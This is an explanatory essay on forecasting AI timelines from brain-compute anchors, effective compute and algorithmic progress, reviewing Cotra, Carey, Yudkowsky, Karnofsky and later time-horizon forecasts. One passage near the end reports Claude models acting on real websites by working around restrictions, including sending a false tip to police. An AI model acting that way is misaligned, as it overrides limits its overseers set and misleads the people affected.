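A 10-gigawatt site would use roughly ten times as much power as today's largest AI data centres. To finish in a year, its chips would have to be about 700 billion times as efficient as those that trained Grok 4, and about 7,000 times as efficient as Landauer's limit allows. In theory, a machine could avoid the limit by hardly ever erasing a bit, but nobody has built one that could do useful work on a scale close to this.

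In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the case for artificial evolution depends on a more efficient search, which would have to save perhaps as many as thirty orders of magnitude of computing. Larger computers have since reduced the saving needed. Runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP may be feasible by 2030, so the search would have to save 12 orders of magnitude on Cotra's total, or 22 to 23 on the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range. Nobody knows whether savings of that size are possible, but they are more plausible than a machine that uses thousands of years of sunlight.

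Energy also affects the childhood milestone for a brain simulated with its metabolism, which is 5.7 × 10^33 FLOP. At Grok 4's efficiency, a run of that size would use more than a century of the world's present electricity generation. The date of 2043 assumes that compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. It is probably too early, because even if chips were 60 times as efficient by then, the run would use nearly two years of present world generation. The date of 2066 assumes that spending stops rising and developers rely on cheaper chips. If efficiency also kept improving until then, the run would need only about 1 per cent of a year's present generation, but few trends in computing can be trusted for four decades.

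### What effective compute measures

Two models can use the same number of FLOP and differ greatly in ability, because developers keep finding better ways to train them. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* defines algorithmic progress as gains in compute efficiency from better algorithms, data and training techniques, which let a model reach the same ability with less computation. Effective compute combines these gains with the physical amount:

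effective compute = FLOP used × gain in efficiency since a reference year

Suppose a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train in 2023 would have taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods of 2020. That is a 20-fold gain in efficiency, and the model has 2 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. Effective compute can rise even when physical compute falls. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

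Sparse networks are one source of such gains. A sparse network uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can store more without doing more arithmetic. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that a network using an eighth of its parameters at a time gets as much from its training as an ordinary network would from three times the compute, or six times if it uses only a thirtieth. The gain from a better design can vary between training runs, however. In the paper's forecast, a 2028 model has 15 times the physical compute of a 2026 model, and a sparser design doubles this to 30 times the effective compute. But the larger model would also need 4.5 times more data than its developers are likely to have, so the paper suggests that the real increase may be only 20-fold.

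### How fast are algorithms improving?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute newer models need to reach a given level of performance. A commonly used rate, based on pre-training, is about threefold a year. Measurements based on later models catching up with earlier ones give much higher rates, as in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. One reader replied that its results for several levels of ability implied a 16- to 26-fold fall in cost each year. The reader thought this was too high for catch-up progress, but that threefold was too low.

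Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The pre-training studies exclude post-training, which has improved a great deal, and distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Distillation can help a company catch up, but the company with the best model has no stronger one to copy. Catch-up rates are therefore a better guide to how soon an ability becomes cheap than to how soon somebody will first achieve it. Prices for using models are an even poorer guide, because they reflect the cost of running a finished model rather than training one. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

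Better data from companies would help settle the rate. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct next token in a text, so a lower number means better prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures but wanted to see them plotted against training FLOP, which OpenAI didn't provide. With both numbers, outsiders could estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better methods. These causes are also hard to separate for Mythos. *Over eight months of progress in two* attributes its sudden improvement partly to research advances that Anthropic has kept confidential and, very likely, partly to more compute.

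### How effective compute changes the dates

Effective compute suits a comparison with Cotra's anchors because Cotra estimated how much compute training would take with 2020 algorithms. The next table adjusts later training runs for algorithmic progress, assumed to be threefold a year from GPT-3's release in May 2020.

| Total, in 2020 terms | Date in physical compute | Date in effective compute |
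|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP, Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor | About 2026 | December 2023, Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| 10^28 FLOP, the same median after her later adjustment | 2027 or 2028 | February 2025, Grok 3 |
| 10^41 FLOP, the evolution anchor | Out of reach | 2035 to 2039 |

Gemini 1.0 Ultra, for example, came out 3.6 years after GPT-3, when the assumed gain was about 50-fold. Its 5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore count as 2.6 × 10^27, more than the first total.

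These dates depend heavily on the assumed rate. If the rate is threefold a year, GPT-4 had 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, less than half of Cotra's original median, but if it is 16-fold, GPT-4 had about 5 × 10^28, several times the adjusted median. An error in the rate compounds every year, so it distorts a long projection far more than an error in the size of one run.

The date for the evolution anchor is the weakest. If physical compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the run that crosses 10^41 in 2039 will use only about 10^32 FLOP, so algorithms will have to be almost a billion times more efficient than in 2020. Researchers have measured algorithmic progress only over a much smaller range. Nobody can test the comparison, because that would require training a 2020 network with 10^41 FLOP. A date in the 2030s rests at best on a guess that algorithms will keep improving at the same pace for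 two decades.

Carey's milestones are different because they count the operations needed to simulate brains. Simulating a childhood with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons takes 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and using sparse networks or better training data for language models doesn't reduce that number. Gemini 1.0 Ultra had far more than 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, but its training run used too few actual operations to simulate that childhood.

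Other discoveries could reduce the computing the simulation needs. If Izhikevich's simpler neuron turned out to be accurate enough, the childhood total would fall to about a hundredth, and a faster way of solving the equations would reduce it too. These would be advances in neuroscience and numerical methods, and measurements of progress in language models can't be used to predict how soon they might come. Carey assumed a machine that learns as efficiently as a person. Better learning algorithms may bring real systems closer to that efficiency without changing the number of FLOP.

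## How well have these milestones worked as forecasts of AI ability?

Forecasters who compared computers with brains have predicted hardware much better than ability. Supercomputers reached Moravec's first estimate of the brain's speed sooner than he predicted, but nobody had a program that could make one think like a person. Cotra came fairly close on how much computing developers would buy, but her median date of about 2050 now looks roughly twenty years too late, mainly because training methods improved much faster than she assumed. Models trained with more computing than a brain does in childhood are now far better than an eighteen-year-old at mathematics and programming, but still worse at some things that most eighteen-year-olds do easily.

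### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In 1988, Moravec estimated the brain's computing speed at 10^13 operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, when he also expected human-level AI. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, writes that supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. They probably reached it earlier, because IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 operations per second by 2005.

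No AI system of 2010 had anything like a person's abilities. Two years later, researchers were excited that AlexNet could sort photographs into categories. Training it took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which a computer running at Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10^13 FLOP per second, could have done in 14 hours. Running that computer for the length of a childhood would take 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 11,000 times as much. Researchers had machines that fast but used very little of their capacity to train networks.

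Moravec's later hardware forecast was also fairly accurate. In 1998 he expected 10^14 instructions per second to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. In 2020, Nvidia began selling the RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card that does roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, for around $1,500. By then he had moved his date for human-level AI to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. Kurzweil's lower estimate of the brain's computing speed was 10^16 calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer reached that speed by 2012, the year of AlexNet, at least fifteen years before he expected human-level AI.

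*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* judges this record surprisingly good because the forecasts have held up better than most people's guesses at the time probably would have. That is fair but a low standard. The late 2020s aren't over, and Moravec's dates were thirty years apart, so one of them was always likely to look reasonable. People also tend to remember the forecasters who turned out to be nearly right.

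Yudkowsky offered a less flattering explanation, citing a rule from the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. He noted that Cotra's 2020 report had done so too. Karnofsky replied that "a few decades" had been a sensible answer for several decades, so repeating it was no sign of error. The rule also fits only loosely, since Moravec's first date was 22 years away and his second about 41.

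### How Cotra combined the anchors

Most of Cotra's forecast depends on three neural-network anchors, which use the brain only to set the size of the model. As with the genome anchor, Cotra assumed a model that does 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience. She guessed that a network working at human speed would run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second, and settled on about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training compute is then:

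training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra calls the seconds per example the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before its performance can be judged. A model that predicts the next word can be scored almost at once, while one that learns to run a research project might have to work for months first. Cotra considered anything from a second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

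The number of examples rises with the number of parameters, to the power of about 0.8. Cotra's genome anchor implied 1.8 × 10^9 examples for a model with 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. The same rule gives a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters:

1.8 × 10^9 × (3 × 10^14 ÷ 7.5 × 10^8)^0.8 = 5.5 × 10^13 examples

If each example lasts a second, training takes about 5 × 10^29 FLOP. Hour-long examples raise this to 2 × 10^33, and year-long examples to 2 × 10^37. Cotra used a range of lengths for each anchor, so her medians differ somewhat from these figures.

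| Hypothesis | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28, after adjustment | 5% |
| Neural network, seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, hours to days | Between 10^31 and 10^38 | 30% |
| Neural network, months to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor implies | | 10% |

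Cotra gave the most weight to examples lasting hours or days. She thought a model trained on them could do much more valuable work than one trained on examples lasting seconds or minutes. She also thought developers would find ways, such as breaking long tasks into parts, to avoid examples lasting months.

She then compared this mixture with a projection of the largest training run anyone could afford each year. This gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to the 2022 review in Astral Codex Ten. Karnofsky's summary of the report gives slightly later dates, with a little over 10 per cent by 2036 and about 50 per cent by 2055.

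Cotra gave the lifetime and evolution anchors a combined weight of only 15 per cent, so her record is mainly a test of the neural-network anchors and her assumptions about growth. It is much weaker evidence about those two milestones.

### Where the 2020 forecast went wrong

In his February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander blames the late date on one input. He relies on a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared the assumptions in Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast with Epoch AI's measurements. Davidson had built on Cotra's approach by adding the effect of AI systems that help with AI research.

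| Growth each year | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute of the largest runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The forecast for physical compute is derived from the other two figures. Over five years, the error is a factor of 3.5 for physical compute and 65 for algorithms. Using Epoch AI's newer figure of fivefold growth a year for language models raises the five-year error in physical compute to a factor of about 18, but algorithms still account for most of the gap.

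Such differences in growth rate matter because Cotra's requirements were so far away, by about twelve orders of magnitude according to Alexander. Covering that distance takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but less than 12 at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than this simple calculation suggests, partly because she limited how much better algorithms could reduce the requirement. For the lifetime anchor, she allowed a hundredfold reduction by 2100.

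Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained later image-recognition networks until they matched AlexNet. A 2019 network needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months, a gain of about 68 per cent a year. Cotra lowered this to around 30 per cent because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad set of abilities.

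The adjustment went in the wrong direction and, on a logarithmic scale, accounts for about a third of the difference between her figure and the later estimate of 200 per cent a year. The rest comes from the choice of AlexNet. Alexander explains that researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on a task as simple as AlexNet's, while the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve.

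But he overstates how much of the problem this solves. He writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's growth figures, but in Crox's own calculation those figures moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift to 2030 came from a separate judgement that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. This cut the estimated requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. Crox admitted that the percentage was hard to support with evidence. Better measurements of growth alone would have improved the forecast a great deal, but they would not have produced today's dates.

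The retrospective also gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, whereas Cotra's original report gives 10^41. The error doesn't affect Alexander's argument, but Cotra's figure is the right one for comparing the anchor with real training runs.

Alexander's claim that the shortest-horizon neural-network anchor has already failed is more doubtful. He argues that models can do most tasks that take a person seconds and are still not transformative. But the horizon refers to how soon a model gets feedback in training, and Cotra thought that skills learned from quick feedback might carry over to longer tasks. Models trained largely to predict the next word can now finish jobs that take people hours. This is some evidence for the anchor, although developers have also trained these models on longer problems.

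No one has yet used as much compute as the anchor's median of 10^31 FLOP. If the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses 1 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP, and algorithms have improved threefold a year since GPT-3, that run will be equivalent to between 1.4 × 10^30 and 6 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Developers could therefore reach the median during 2027. Cotra gave this anchor four times the weight of the lifetime anchor, so the date it is reached matters more to her forecast than any of the childhood crossings.

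### Can a brain's computing put a date on AI?

The dispute over the method is older than Cotra's report. In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used to train AI had grown enormously, and two readers drew opposite conclusions. Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, thought the finding was a reason for pessimism about further progress. He reasoned that if the improvement people had already seen in AI had taken such a huge increase in compute, then each increase had produced less improvement than they thought, and developers could not afford to continue for long.

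Crox replied that ability depends on compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If compute was higher than expected, then either the algorithms were worse than people had thought or the systems were more capable. He accepted that the algorithms were probably worse, but he did not think this made human-level AI more distant, because training runs might match a brain's lifetime of computing before they stopped growing. He preferred brain estimates between 10^13 and 10^16 over Carey's median, and expected a run to match eighteen years of brain activity within five years, even if growth slowed.

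He was right about that. Eighteen years at 10^16 FLOP/s is 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, used almost four times as much in training. Garfinkel was right that the growth couldn't last, but he was too pessimistic about progress. GPT-3 used only twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero but could do a far wider range of things. Training a network on text instead of one game mattered more than the extra compute.

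Yudkowsky makes a more basic objection, that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first, but they know almost nothing about the other two. He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the current minimum.

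He was also confident that a good enough designer could build a mind with less computing than the brain uses. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in sequence. A sequential machine can always imitate a parallel one that does the same total number of operations, but a parallel machine often can't imitate a sequential one. Neurons are also noisy, and need more parts than a chip to do exact arithmetic. These are good reasons to doubt that a mind needs as much computing as a brain uses, but they don't show how long people will take to learn to build one with less.

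Karnofsky accepted much of this in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error, as Cotra's calculation supposes. He expected many narrower systems to spread through the economy, bringing in money, data and new ideas, until some combination of them could automate enough research. He found the calculation useful because it gave a date by which even the crude method should be affordable. By then, somebody would probably have used it or found a cheaper one.

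| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Yudkowsky answered that the bound holds only if the crude method would work. He suspected that a GPT-style network the size of a human brain, trained by the methods of the time, would level off not far above GPT-3, at about the ability people then imagined GPT-4 would have. Karnofsky thought a similar design would probably work, given decades of improvement.

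So far the evidence favours Karnofsky. Developers have built large neural networks far more capable than GPT-4, and they still train them by adjusting parameters to reduce an error. This is an imperfect test because developers also added new kinds of training and let models reason at length before answering. However, one of Karnofsky's supporting arguments has weakened. He expected that by 2100 somebody could afford as many computations as all animals in history had done. That would take too much energy unless better algorithms removed the need for nearly all of the physical computing.

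A loose bound is also hard to get wrong. Karnofsky's view that it would be mildly surprising if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060 fits its arrival in either 2030 or 2059. His limits on the probability of its arrival by 2036 were more informative. He had little sympathy for estimates above 50 per cent, which many forecasters now give.

### The 2026 reply to Alexander

In a retrospective favorable to Cotra, Alexander argues that AI did improve smoothly with effective compute, as she assumed, and that the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected never happened. A critic replied that it had happened. Since 2024, developers have improved models by having them compute more while they answer, which changed the relation between training compute and ability that Cotra relied on. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less than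 ten times as much as GPT-4.

Other participants thought this made less difference. In their view, the new method gave developers perhaps two years of progress at almost no cost. But long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so nobody can scale up their length as far as they can scale up training.

The critic also objected that averaging can't rescue an estimate if one of the guesses behind it is irrelevant to the question. When someone estimates a quantity from five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. The critic thought the guess about how much computing nematodes do was irrelevant, and that a method which produced it deserved little trust elsewhere.

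The suspicion is reasonable, but it proves less than the critic thought. Removing the evolution anchor barely changes the date, and the largest known error was in a measurement of algorithms, unrelated to biology. The critic also said that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right. Yudkowsky did expect AI sooner, and he offered even odds on 2030 in a bet that Astral Codex Ten describes as not totally serious, but he gave few other numbers to check. Cotra's forecast allowed a 10 per cent chance by 2031, so its date can't be proved wrong for decades. However, her growth assumptions have already turned out to be wrong, and by 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

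### Ranking brains and networks together

A better test of the milestones would be whether compute predicts ability across both brains and machines. Some people have compared the two informally. Cotra thought her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which didn't seem obviously wrong to her. Guille Costa, an Open Philanthropy intern, looked for the most impressive things honeybees do and concluded that AI systems could probably do them too, according to Karnofsky's summary.

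In 2022, one forecaster ranked eight brains or parts of brains alongside nine artificial networks. The forecaster estimated the total computing for each brain by multiplying its number of synapses by about 100 operations a second and by the time the animal takes to mature.

| System | Compute over training or growing up | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 10^11 | A roundworm's behaviour |
| DQN | 4 × 10^15 | Atari games |
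| Honeybee | 10^17 | A bee's behaviour |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 | Sorting photographs |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 | Professional-level Go |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | Hunting, play, curiosity |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | Tools and planning |
| VPT | 5 × 10^22 | Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
| Human | 10^25 | General intelligence |

The order looks sensible, and the forecaster concluded that compute explains most of the differences in intelligence. Extending the trend put the arrival of AI as capable as a person between 2026 and 2032, with a 75 per cent chance of it arriving by 2032.

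The ranking is too uncertain to support such a strong conclusion. Nobody gave a cat and AlphaGo the same test, so how their abilities rank is a matter of opinion. The brain figures also depend on the assumed rate of 100 operations a second. At one a second, which is nearer the firing rates that Carlsmith used, the raven's figure falls below AlphaGo's, and a person's, at 2 × 10^23, falls below GPT-3's. The trend would still slope upwards, but the date it gives for human-level AI would already have passed by 2020.

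Some animals are exceptions too. The long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person. The forecaster suggested that it matures faster and has less to learn from in the open ocean. That may be right, but a rule that needs a new explanation for each exception is hard to test. The list also includes the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum until 2022. They did about 5 × 10^28 operations, more than any known AI training run, but learned nothing, so compute predicts ability only among systems that use it to learn.

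### AI beside an eighteen-year-old

Under Carey's milestone, a model trained with a childhood's compute can be compared directly with a person who has just finished childhood. Karnofsky's summary likens GPT-3 to a person who spends no more than a second thinking about each word. GPT-3 was trained with less than a childhood's compute, even at Carlsmith's estimate. At the same estimate, GPT-4 used about 37 childhoods' worth of compute and Grok 4 used nearly 900. At Carey's median, the largest models of 2026 have probably only just reached one childhood's worth.

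In mathematics, the best systems are now far ahead of almost any eighteen-year-old. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reports that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted an unreleased model's solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 research problems in October 2026.

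The results in programming are similar. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 world finals of the main university programming contest, while the best student team solved eleven. These results show what AI can do in an era of childhood-scale training runs, but the companies haven't published how much compute they used to train these systems, so we can't tell what AI can do with one childhood of compute.

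Models are weak at learning and at working when no one has set them a clear problem. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes two limits that its forecasters take seriously: models need far more data than people, and they don't keep learning from experience once in use. Kokotajlo, one of those forecasters, was unsure how much progress developers had made on either, and wouldn't have been surprised if they had come only a small part of the way to human level. A school leaver knows a new job much better after three months, while a model mostly has to rely on notes or wait for its developers to retrain it.

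ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that the gap between AI and people on unfamiliar games has narrowed. AI's judgement can fail in stranger ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites when it should have stopped, usually by working around a restriction. In one case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Nearly all eighteen-year-olds would know not to send a false tip to the police, even though few of them could solve an Olympiad problem.

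Today's models meet none of Carey's conditions about learning efficiency, built-in knowledge and data, so their mix of abilities is about what we should expect. We can't infer from it whether a childhood's compute would be enough for a system that did meet those conditions.

### What forecasters use now

When the best models could barely hold a conversation, forecasters had few guides besides these milestones to how much compute human-level AI might need. Now they can measure what models do and extend the trend. The most popular measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a person takes to do a software task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites METR's finding that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

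The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in December 2025, uses that trend in place of a brain estimate. It still measures progress in effective compute, but the amount needed is the amount at which time horizons would be long enough for AI to replace a company's whole coding staff. With the model's middle settings, the forecast date for this is around 2032. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also considered extrapolating the revenue of AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion near the end of 2031. That is close to the size of the world economy, so growth must slow before then unless AI can do nearly everything.

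Time horizons have a problem of their own, because nobody knows what length corresponds to replacing a programmer. In 2026, the team therefore gave more weight to how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's middle guess was that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19:

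log₂(19) × 5 months = 21 months

Counting from mid-2026, that gives a date of spring 2028. The inputs are shaky. Companies rely partly on surveys of their own staff, and a controlled METR study found a speed-up of only 4 to 20 per cent, which METR thought was an underestimate. But unlike a guess about nematodes, these inputs can be checked again by anyone in six months.

Compute remains important to these forecasts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that growing compute probably drove the trend in time horizons, directly and by letting researchers run more experiments. If so, the trend should slow when compute growth does, whether or not the largest training runs have matched a brain.
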